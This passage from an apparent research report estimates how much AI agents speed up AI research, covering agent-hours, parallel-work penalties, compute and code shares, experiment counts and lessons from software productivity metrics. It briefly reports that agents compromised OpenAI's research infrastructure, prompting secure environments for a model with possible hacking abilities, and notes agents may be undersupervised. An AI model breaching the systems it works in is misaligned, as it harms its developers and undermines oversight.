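Supervision limits how far this can go. At 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes of attention. At October's 45.6 agent-hours, that falls to about 10.5 minutes. Either most agent-hours need very little supervision, or much of the work is getting less supervision than it needs.

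The weakest step is judging how long a person would have taken. Epoch AI had language models estimate this for code that 41 core contributors added to the public Codex repository. By the models' estimates, on 8% of the days a contributor added code in the second quarter of 2026, that day's work would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Some people are evidently producing code much faster than anyone could by hand, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently, and longer code is not necessarily more valuable. The public repository also does not record how long the agents ran, so the estimates cannot give a rate per agent-hour.

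### The penalty for working in parallel

Even a correct replacement rate can overstate the benefit. The 155 researcher-days in the example consist of many tasks done in parallel. Some agents will try the same idea, some will need results that others have not finished, and all of them will compete for the attention of the same 100 people. Human teams have the same problems, which is why Cotra does not equate a tenfold uplift with a team of ten.

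A common way to represent this is to raise the amount of labour to a power between zero and one:

effective labour = (number of workers)^λ

With an exponent λ of 1, there is no penalty, and effective labour grows in proportion to the number of workers. At 0.5, ten times as many workers give 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the effective labour, and a hundred times as many workers give ten times the effective labour. At 0.7, ten times as many workers give about five times the effective labour. The result is in the same units as serial labour acceleration, so it can go into the formulas for research speed.

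| Human hours replaced per agent-hour | Researcher-days gained | Total labour, compared with 100 researchers alone | Effective labour at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 1.31x | 1.14x |
| 0.5 | 155 | 2.55x | 1.60x |
| 3 | 930 | 10.3x | 3.21x |

With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, which accounts for limited compute, the last column implies that algorithmic progress is 1.08, 1.29 or 1.90 times as fast. The same ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is therefore consistent with both an 8% and a 90% speedup.

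The value of λ for AI agents is very uncertain, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Agents could lose less productivity than people when working in parallel, because they can read each other's complete logs and do not need meetings. They could also lose more, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. The formula may also be wrong for large numbers of workers. It has no upper limit, so enough extra workers can match any speedup, but Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched Anthropic's.

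A developer could investigate this by randomly assigning teams different caps on the number of agents they can run. If doubling a team's total labour, people and agents together, raised its useful output by about 40%, λ would be close to 0.5. The developer would have to either hold the team's experiment compute fixed or increase it in proportion to labour, and account for that choice in the analysis. Otherwise a shortage of compute could be mistaken for a coordination problem.

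A developer also risks applying the penalty twice. If it estimates its replacement rate from agents working alone, it still needs to allow for duplicated work, but an estimate based on what whole teams accomplished with all their agents running already includes much of the penalty.

### The share of compute for internal inference

Agents run on the same kinds of chips that train models and serve customers. As a developer automates its research, the share of its compute going to internal inference should therefore rise. This is part of the twelfth metric proposed by Chan and colleagues, the distribution of compute usage. They divide a company's compute among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. The share for internal inference is:

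internal inference share = compute for internal inference / total compute × 100

Chan and colleagues measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, but companies often record it in chip-hours. An activity's share of compute can differ between the two units, because chips usually perform fewer operations per second when generating text than when training. Some jobs are also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts. This is technically inference but belongs under post-training. If an agent launches a small training run, the run counts as an experiment, and only the agent's own processing counts as internal inference. Chan and colleagues suggest labelling the jobs on a company's clusters with one classifier and its internal agent and chat logs with another.

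Internal inference can grow simply because the company is growing, so they recommend comparing it with external deployment. Suppose a company uses 4% of its compute for internal inference and 30% for customers. If both grow along with the company, their ratio stays the same. If internal inference rises to 8% while customers still use 30%, the ratio doubles, which suggests more automation. But the ratio would also double if customer usage fell by half and internal use didn't change. More efficient models can also hide automation, because the same agents need less compute.

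The allocation can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to automation, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. The company had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it required the model to run in more secure research environments. Within a week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute tends to move to other uses when new controls restrict one of them. The allocation measured that week would not have been representative of a typical month.

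Unless the company gets more chips, using a larger share of its compute to run agents internally leaves less for experiments or training. A speedup estimate that holds experiment compute fixed leaves out this reduction.

Chan and colleagues consider the distribution fairly easy to collect, since companies track compute closely for planning. They also consider it highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Outsiders can estimate only a rough distribution from spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

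### Capital share of research spending

The thirteenth metric applies the same idea to money:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

The total includes all costs, such as staff and compute. If AI takes over work from people, more of the budget should go to compute and less to pay. Companies already record these costs for their budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could make the figures easier to compare. Chan and colleagues consider the metric less sensitive than the distribution of compute because it reveals little about a company's techniques.

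Training costs, however, can easily affect the capital share more than automation does. A company that spends $1.4 billion on compute, $500 million on research staff and $100 million on other research costs has a capital share of 70%. If it adds $200 million of compute for agents, the share rises to about 73%. If it instead spends an extra $2 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 85%, although no additional work has been automated. Higher chip prices or wasteful use of compute would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which helps separate inference spending from training spending.

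Dividing spending on internal inference by spending on research staff would be a more direct measure. In the example, the new agents add 0.4 to this ratio, and the larger training run adds nothing. OpenAI's November account compared agent use with human labour costs. Such a ratio should use the company's own cost of inference, because list prices would add a profit margin that the company never pays.

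Pay can also move either measure in the wrong direction. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes people more productive while some essential tasks still depend on them. If companies bid up salaries for the few people who can do those tasks, staff spending could grow as fast as compute spending. The capital share would then stay flat while agents took over more of the work.

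## Share of code and experiments produced by AI

The figures that describe AI-written code are easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines of code a month by hand. She now merges 4,000, of which AI agents wrote 3,600, but 2,000 of the new lines are for an unused dashboard. AI's share of her code is 90% and her total output has quadrupled, but her useful output has only doubled. Her research has sped up by less than that, because coding is only part of her job.

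### What AI's share of code measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* attributes a similar figure to Greg Brockman. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but their figures included scripts and experimental code.

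To calculate the share, a developer has to know who wrote each line. It can have its coding agents add a note to each commit naming the model as an author, then count the lines in those commits. This credits AI with a whole commit even if a researcher rewrote half of it, and credits the researcher with any code she pasted from a chatbot. A developer can instead log the text its agents produce and look for the same lines in the merged code. That works better for mixed commits but misses a line if someone has renamed a variable in it. Ordinary software, rather than a person or an AI model, also generates some files. If these make up 10% of the code, AI's share can't exceed 90%.

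Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its tagging has gaps and some of the remaining lines are automatically generated. Its report that output per engineer is eight times its old level supports this. If both figures cover the same code, the part not credited to Claude could be as much as a fifth of current output, or 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did before they had agents, and one employee had gone about five months without writing any. Much of the remainder is probably generated code or work by Claude that the tagging missed.

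AI's share of code becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. It can rise from 80% to 90% because agents write 2.25 times as much code, or because people write less than half as much as before while agents write the same amount. From 90%, the share can rise by at most ten more points, however much output grows. Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025. If so, the share could at most have doubled over the next two quarters, while output per person more than tripled.

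AI can also write a high share of the lines while people do most of the thinking. Anthropic has a separate index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by how long people spend on them, and Claude itself produces some of the ratings. It is still more useful than the share of code, because it covers other kinds of work and has plenty of room to rise.

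### How much code each person merges

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. Kwa reports that they reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic gives inconsistent baselines for the eightfold rise, citing 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Using 2024 alone should give about the same result as using 2021 to 2024, because output was flat over those years. Including 2025 would raise the average, so eight times that average would be a larger increase. Anthropic also attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical engineer", but the figure is a mean, which a few people with very high output could raise while the median engineer gained much less.

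Code output had already reached 2.5 times its old level with earlier models, so METR (2026) oversimplifies when it credits the whole eightfold rise to Claude Mythos Preview. More importantly, METR argues that code production is hard to translate into research productivity. Anthropic agrees that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Anthropic does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one of the problems that made line counts unpopular with software managers long before AI.

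A line count can also jump because someone merges code written elsewhere. When Epoch AI estimated the human effort behind code added to the Codex repository, it removed wholesale imports and changes that engineers had withdrawn and later merged again. Only six of 7,524 changes fell into these groups, and removing them did not alter the trend. Line counts are more vulnerable to imports, because a single one can bring in an entire program. One alternative to counting lines is to estimate effort, as Epoch AI did by taking the median of three AI models' estimates for each change. But the models saw each change's line count, its description and a sample of its code, so unnecessarily long code could still affect their estimates.

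### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out how much more useful research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they merge eight times as much code. He starts by treating research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^b × other work^(1−b)

Here b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He assumes that AI does nothing for the other work, so its quantity stays the same and only the code term changes. If M is the multiple by which code output grew, then:

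researcher uplift = M^b

Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Each doubling of code then raises research output by about 41%, and eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The same formula gives 1.58 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.41 for the first quarter of 2026. These figures are for the uplift to researchers' labour, not to overall progress.

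The simple formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can stand in for the other. With a high σ, a researcher can replace careful thought by building and trying many versions. With a low σ, extra code is of little use until somebody decides what to do with it. The simple formula corresponds to σ = 1. Kwa's general form is:

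research output = [b × code^ρ + (1−b) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Writing g for the number of times faster people code per hour and U for researcher uplift, and assuming that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research, he derives:

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For any chosen σ, the two equations determine both g and U. The table uses these equations with b = 0.5, and adds the late-2025 multiple and a hypothetical future multiple of 20.

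| σ | Coding speedup per hour, if M = 8 | Time spent coding, if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 2.5 | Uplift if M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x | 1.72x | 3.36x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 1.58x | 4.47x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 1.45x | 5.96x |

When M is 8, uplift barely changes with σ. If σ is 0.5, coding must have become 23 times faster, because people spend only a third as much time on it as before and still produce eight times as much. They gain mainly from the time this frees for other work. If σ is 2, people have moved most of their time into coding, so a 4.8-fold speedup is enough to explain the same output.

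A higher σ therefore has two opposite effects on the estimate. It implies a smaller coding speedup, which lowers uplift, but it also makes that speedup more valuable, because people can shift their time towards the activity that became faster. For values of σ near 1, the net effect is approximately:

change in ln U ≈ b(1−b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The two terms in the square brackets cancel when ln M is 2, so M = e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this, which Kwa calls a fun mathematical coincidence. It will not last if code output keeps growing. At 20 times the old output, uplift could be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.0 for the same range of σ. Kwa estimated that output might already have passed 10 times the old level by the end of June.

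The eightfold rise also constrains σ. If σ were zero, code would be useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers who already spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times faster and take up 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

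In the online discussion of the note, one reader pointed out that the argument can be reversed. Someone confident that code cannot replace much other work could conclude that Anthropic's staff are spending their time badly. The line count is not enough to determine which conclusion is right. Data on how researchers' time has shifted would help, because a large move away from coding would suggest a low σ.

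### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than the code that controls a large training run. Kwa therefore made a second version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. In this version, coding still takes half of researchers' time, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of code is 0.5, so neither easily replaces the other. He assumes the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code.

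Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines, they must now be 22.6 times faster at low-stakes code and 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code. They now spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, but it makes up nearly three quarters of the lines. They write about twelve times as much low-stakes code as before and about four times as much high-stakes code. The total output is worth 6.2 times as much as before, and uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

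Uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.66 if it took up 30%. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would require low-stakes coding to be more than 45 times faster. Uplift depends somewhat more on the elasticity in this version. With a 90% share, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 can move uplift by 11%, compared with 3% in the version with one kind of code.

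Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, and gives about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That is in the middle of the range from this second version, before correcting for unnecessarily long code.

### How much of the extra code is useful

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was longer when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of code length with AI to code length without it was 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa takes 1.83 as a "sketchy" central estimate, which reduces the code multiple from 8 to about 4.4. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

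Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output reached 2.5 times its old level, and in his experience the later models are not much wordier, so wordiness cannot explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8. This is a good argument, but the correction could still be large. If the first rise to 2.5 were entirely wordiness, people would be producing 3.2 times as much real code as before, and the simple formula would give an uplift of only 1.8. Kwa also accepts that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

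Readers of the note disagreed about how many more lines AI uses than people do. One guessed 25% to 66% more for the same functionality, or 50% to 100% more counting superfluous tests and instruction files for agents. This reader expected people to clean up production code but not research code. Another replied with a wider range, 25% to 150% more, and suggested an experiment. A developer could have a model delete as many lines as possible from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If the AI code shrank much more, the difference would measure its excess length. The developer could run the test separately on research and production code.

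Extra code can also do something new that hardly matters. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. People at METR have used AI to build a web page for watching long agent runs and a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, neither of which they would have written by hand. Kwa argues that such code still has some value. If an agent makes a tool 25 times faster to build, and someone sensibly chooses to spend time building it, the tool should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand.

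This argument depends on people choosing well when to use AI. Kwa acknowledges that they may write code with AI because it is fun, convenient or company policy. In the same METR trial, developers thought that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

Code can also be valuable to the company without advancing its research. One reader suspected that most of Anthropic's extra code was for products such as Claude Code. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 and cut one class of errors in the company's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes count towards merged code, but they improve models only indirectly, if at all. A developer could avoid this problem by reporting its research code separately.

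The number of people in the denominator may have changed too. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople started writing small programs with Claude, they would probably lower the average, and the rise among engineers would be greater than eightfold. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise even if nobody produced more. Kwa considers a large effect of this kind unlikely.

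Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a twofold uplift for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value, leaving roughly 2.5 times as much real code. He was also more concerned than Kwa about which people the figure covered.

The table applies the simple formula to these corrections and varies the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI.

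| Increase in real code | 30% of time coding | 50% of time coding | 70% of time coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, with no correction | 1.87x | 2.83x | 4.29x |
| 4.4x, if AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.56x | 2.09x | 2.81x |
| 2.5x, Rush's suggestion | 1.32x | 1.58x | 1.90x |

The share of time spent coding matters much more than the elasticity that Kwa examined. Even without any correction, uplift is below two if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding. But Kwa's main estimate excludes any help AI may give with the rest of the job. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the uplift estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The count of merged lines is good evidence that AI is helping substantially, but it can't show that uplift exceeds two without better data on how wordy the code is and how researchers spend their time.

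### Experiments per researcher

Experiments are closer to research progress than code is. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Fortune (2026) described this as experiments per researcher, but the two averages can move differently. If agents let 50 people who never ran experiments start running one a week, the average for all researchers rises, while the average for active experimenters may fall.

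The increase coincided with growing use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Suppose a researcher ran ten experiments a week last year, each using 100 chip-hours. If she now runs 30 of the same size, she uses three times as much compute, which could explain the whole increase. If she instead runs 30 experiments of 33 chip-hours each, her total compute is almost the same. AI may have made it easier to set up many small tests, but she may also learn less from each one. A developer should therefore report total compute and the compute used by a typical experiment alongside the number of experiments.

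Events in August 2026 make OpenAI's record harder to interpret. The company had restricted some training after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. If the count includes these runs, some of the increase came from repairing the research environment. OpenAI later shifted compute from Astra to other models, which could also have changed how many experiments researchers ran and how large they were.

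More experiments don't necessarily yield more discoveries, as the mistaken comparison in the data-filter example showed. A software engineer who commented on Kwa's note said that agents made it easier to test product ideas, but that good ideas came along about as often as before. Anthropic has the opposite problem, with far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. In either case, the number of experiments could keep rising while the choice of what to test or adopt limited progress. Counting the improvements that teams adopt in a core training run would better measure the experiments' value, although those improvements differ greatly in size.

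### Requests for help

OpenAI also tracks how often researchers ask other people for technical support. New posts per day have fallen in one of the main internal channels for such questions, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by humans. Attendance at office hours has also fallen. OpenAI staff describe agents as very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure, which is consistent with both declines.

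This is indirect evidence, but wordy code cannot inflate it, and extra compute would more likely increase the number of questions than reduce it. Each question an agent answers can save time for both the researcher who is stuck and the colleague who would have helped. But the number of posts could also fall because infrastructure became more reliable, documentation improved, or researchers asked colleagues privately. A developer could test these explanations by dividing posts by the number of experiments and checking whether the decline is steepest for the kinds of problem that agents handle best.

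Converting the number of posts into a speedup requires knowing how long people used to wait for answers and what they did in the meantime. The number also may not reflect a drawback of asking Claude instead of a colleague. An employee quoted by Anthropic described doing so as faster, but also as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

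## What measuring software teams has taught

Software companies were trying to measure programmers' productivity decades before AI wrote any of their code. Much of what they learned applies to an AI developer counting merged lines of code and experiments, although research is harder to measure than ordinary software development.

### Lines of code, function points and story points

Lines of code are a poor measure of a programmer's output, though they were an obvious first choice because a computer can count them. One programmer may need 200 lines for something that takes another 2,000. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 100 clear ones improves the program but lowers the line count by 400. If managers reward people by the line, programmers earn more for writing the tangled version.

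Function points, which Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed in 1979, avoid this by counting what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces, weighted by complexity. Two programs that do the same things get the same score, however long they are. But counting requires trained people to make many judgements, and work that users can't see adds little to the score. The measure would therefore miss much of AI research, since a more efficient training algorithm adds no new function to count.

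Story points are a team's estimates of how much effort its planned tasks will take, relative to each other. They help the team decide how much to take on next month, but they fail as a measure of productivity because the unit isn't fixed. A team can double its score by doubling its estimates. Story points could also hide an acceleration, because the team may start calling a five-point task a two-point task once agents make it easy, and its monthly total could stay flat while it gets far more done.

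### DORA and SPACE

The DORA measures, named after Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, ignore the amount of code and look at how a team delivers changes to users:

- Deployment frequency: how often the team releases changes
- Lead time: how long a finished piece of code takes to reach users
- Change failure rate: the share of releases that cause a failure
- Recovery time: how long the team takes to restore service afterwards

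The first two metrics measure speed and the other two measure stability. A team that skips its tests can improve the first two, but it will probably do worse on the others. Writing wordier code improves none of them. Their main weakness is that they don't show why a result changed. A longer lead time could come from slow reviews, slow tests or a manager who takes a week to approve changes.

Nicole Forsgren, who co-created DORA, and five colleagues published a broader framework called SPACE in 2021. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. SPACE lets teams choose their own metrics, but recommends covering at least three of the five dimensions and asking people about their experience in at least one metric, so that teams can notice when one metric improves at the expense of another. For code review, a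 company might count completed reviews, ask reviewers whether their load is fair, and rate how thoughtful their comments are. It could then see whether comments were getting worse as the number of reviews rose.

In SPACE's terms, agent-hours, merged lines and numbers of experiments all measure activity. Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, a newsletter account of a 2026 panel with all six SPACE authors, reports their unease about relying on such measures. Jenna Butler said that AI was bringing back line counts and similar metrics, and that people were forgetting why these had been a poor guide in isolation. Chandra Maddila pointed out that one developer with many agents can now produce an extraordinary amount of code for review, so the amount is almost no guide to quality. The newsletter's author, another of the six, had found that communication and collaboration, which activity counts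 do not measure, was the only dimension that most developers did not think AI had improved.

### The dispute over McKinsey's proposal

In 2023, McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* proposed adding several metrics to DORA and SPACE. These included how much time developers spend coding and testing rather than on integration and release, scores for people's skills, and how much each person contributes to a team's backlog. McKinsey agreed that lines of code and commits were too simple as measures of productivity. It said nearly 20 companies had used its approach, with early results such as 20 to 30% fewer defects reported by customers. Without a comparison group, these results don't show that measuring caused the improvement.

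Two software engineers, Beck and Orosz, replied within weeks with *measuring developer productivity*, which describes software work as a chain from effort to output, outcome and impact. Planning and coding a feature is effort, and the feature itself is output. If customers then get stuck less often, that is an outcome, and the extra revenue is impact. Measures from early in the chain are easy to collect and to assign to a person, but also easy to game. Profit is much harder to game, but nearly impossible to divide among individual engineers. Beck and Orosz counted four of McKinsey's five new metrics as measures of effort or output.

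Kent Beck's main evidence comes from Facebook, where developer surveys gave useful feedback for about a year. The company then turned the answers into a score, which began to appear in performance reviews, and raising it eventually became a goal. Managers started offering engineers good reviews in exchange for top survey scores.

This is one person's recollection, and it concerns surveys rather than McKinsey's new metrics. But an example in McKinsey's article supports the criticism. One company found that its most talented developers were spending "excessive time" on design sessions and on coordinating with other teams, so it changed their roles to let them code more. This may have raised their individual output, but it could also have slowed down everyone who was waiting for a design. At an AI developer whose agents write most of the code, the same change would move the best people into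 coding and away from the work that agents do least.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

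To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times its old level at April 2026 usage levels. This main estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison group also had some unrecorded AI use, which would make the true effect larger than estimated. About a third of the 113 developers with no recorded use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

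Although they had been told to double a metric, these developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to raise it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, though some of the added length could be verbose code. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

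The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise either, but this is only partly reassuring, because people were reading less of the code and some faults may take longer to find. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target metric did not reflect the decline in human review or any resulting delay in finding faults.

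The study also shows that AI usage can grow much faster than output. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, with many new projects and no limits on AI budgets. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The study had no release records, so it can't show whether customers got more or better software.

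### From commits to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output further along the chain. They studied more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and matched each new AI user with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. The table gives the average change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool.

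| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The study's best-known result is that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Both numbers add up separate estimates for different kinds of tools, so no single group of developers showed a 180% gain. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The total for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because the researchers could not isolate their contribution. Without those agents, the gain in commits is 145%, still far more than 30%. The estimates for releases cover only the minority of developers who had published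 a release shortly before adopting the tool.

The percentages are also averages across people, which can be much higher than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 109% average may therefore overstate the growth in a company's total output.

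The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort at the next stage stays the same, then:

growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, and would raise releases, five steps after lines of code, by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably helped with the later stages too. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve.

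An elasticity of 0.25 is well below the minimum of 0.5 that Kwa inferred for Anthropic. The two are not directly comparable, because his is between code and all other research work, while this one is between neighbouring stages of software production. But it makes his minimum look less certain.

Use of new software also didn't rise with the amount released. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept declining. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have only so much time to find and try them. Their data exclude companies' internal software, which includes most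 of what an AI developer builds for research, and end too early to cover the latest agents.

### Applying the lessons to AI research

In AI research, the chain runs from code to experiments, findings, improvements that a team adopts, and finally a better model. The software studies suggest measuring as late in this chain as possible, because gains in code can disappear at later steps. They also suggest pairing every measure of speed with one of quality. The DORA measures have rough counterparts in research, though most are harder to interpret.

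| DORA measure | Possible research counterpart | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Improvements adopted in each core training run | Improvements differ greatly in size |
| Lead time | Time from proposing an idea to deciding whether to adopt it | Much of it may be spent waiting for compute |
| Change failure rate | Share of adopted improvements that the team later removes | Some faults appear only at full scale |
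| Recovery time | Time to restart a training run after a failure | Few; this is close to the original |

Such measures make more sense for teams than for individuals. At the company that ordered a doubling, developers who wrote pull requests looked twice as productive while their reviewers took on the extra work. Similarly, a researcher who launches 30 experiments may delay colleagues who need the same chips. Someone who talks the team out of a training run that would have failed may save months of work without producing anything countable.

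A developer should also expect its best metric to change as the bottleneck moves from writing code to reviews, compute or deciding what to try next. Recording how long work waits at each stage would show where the bottleneck is.

Luck matters much more in research than in ordinary software development. Suppose a team tests ten ideas a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of working. The team has a 35% chance of finding nothing and a 26% chance of finding at least two improvements, so one year's results are weak evidence of how productive it was. Twenty such teams would find 20 improvements on average, but their total could easily be 15 one year and 25 the next with no change in productivity.

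Failure also means something different in research. A software release that breaks is a defect, but an experiment that shows an idea doesn't work can save the developer from wasting a large training run on it. An experiment that fails because of a bug or an unfair comparison teaches much less. A developer that counted both kinds of experiment as failures would encourage its researchers to test only safe ideas, so it should track them separately.

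Downloads at least show that somebody wanted an app, but there is no similar count for a better training method. Its users are a few colleagues, who have to judge it from small experiments whose results may not hold at full scale. The number of people using the finished model is a poor substitute because it also depends on price, marketing and the product built around the model.

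## Asking researchers and running controlled trials

A developer can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues propose surveys as their sixth metric and consider them easy to run, because most companies already survey their staff. Surveys also cover work that leaves little trace in logs, such as deciding what to try next. But researchers may interpret a question differently than the developer intended, and they may misjudge their own productivity. A controlled trial can measure this error, although trials have become harder to run as AI has improved.

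### How wording changes the answer

A researcher who says AI makes her "50% faster" may mean that her tasks take half as long, a speedup of 2x, or that she gets 50% more done per hour, a speedup of 1.5x. Asking for an answer in hours or months avoids this ambiguity, but the developer still has to choose what to ask about.

| Question | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours did AI save you on this task? | Time saved on one task | People use AI where it helps most |
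| How long would last month's work have taken you without AI? | Speed of work | Includes tasks they would have skipped |
| How long would equally valuable work have taken you without AI? | Value of work | Hard to imagine |
| Could the model replace a newly hired junior researcher? | Capability of the model | Researchers may gain a lot while the answer stays "no" |

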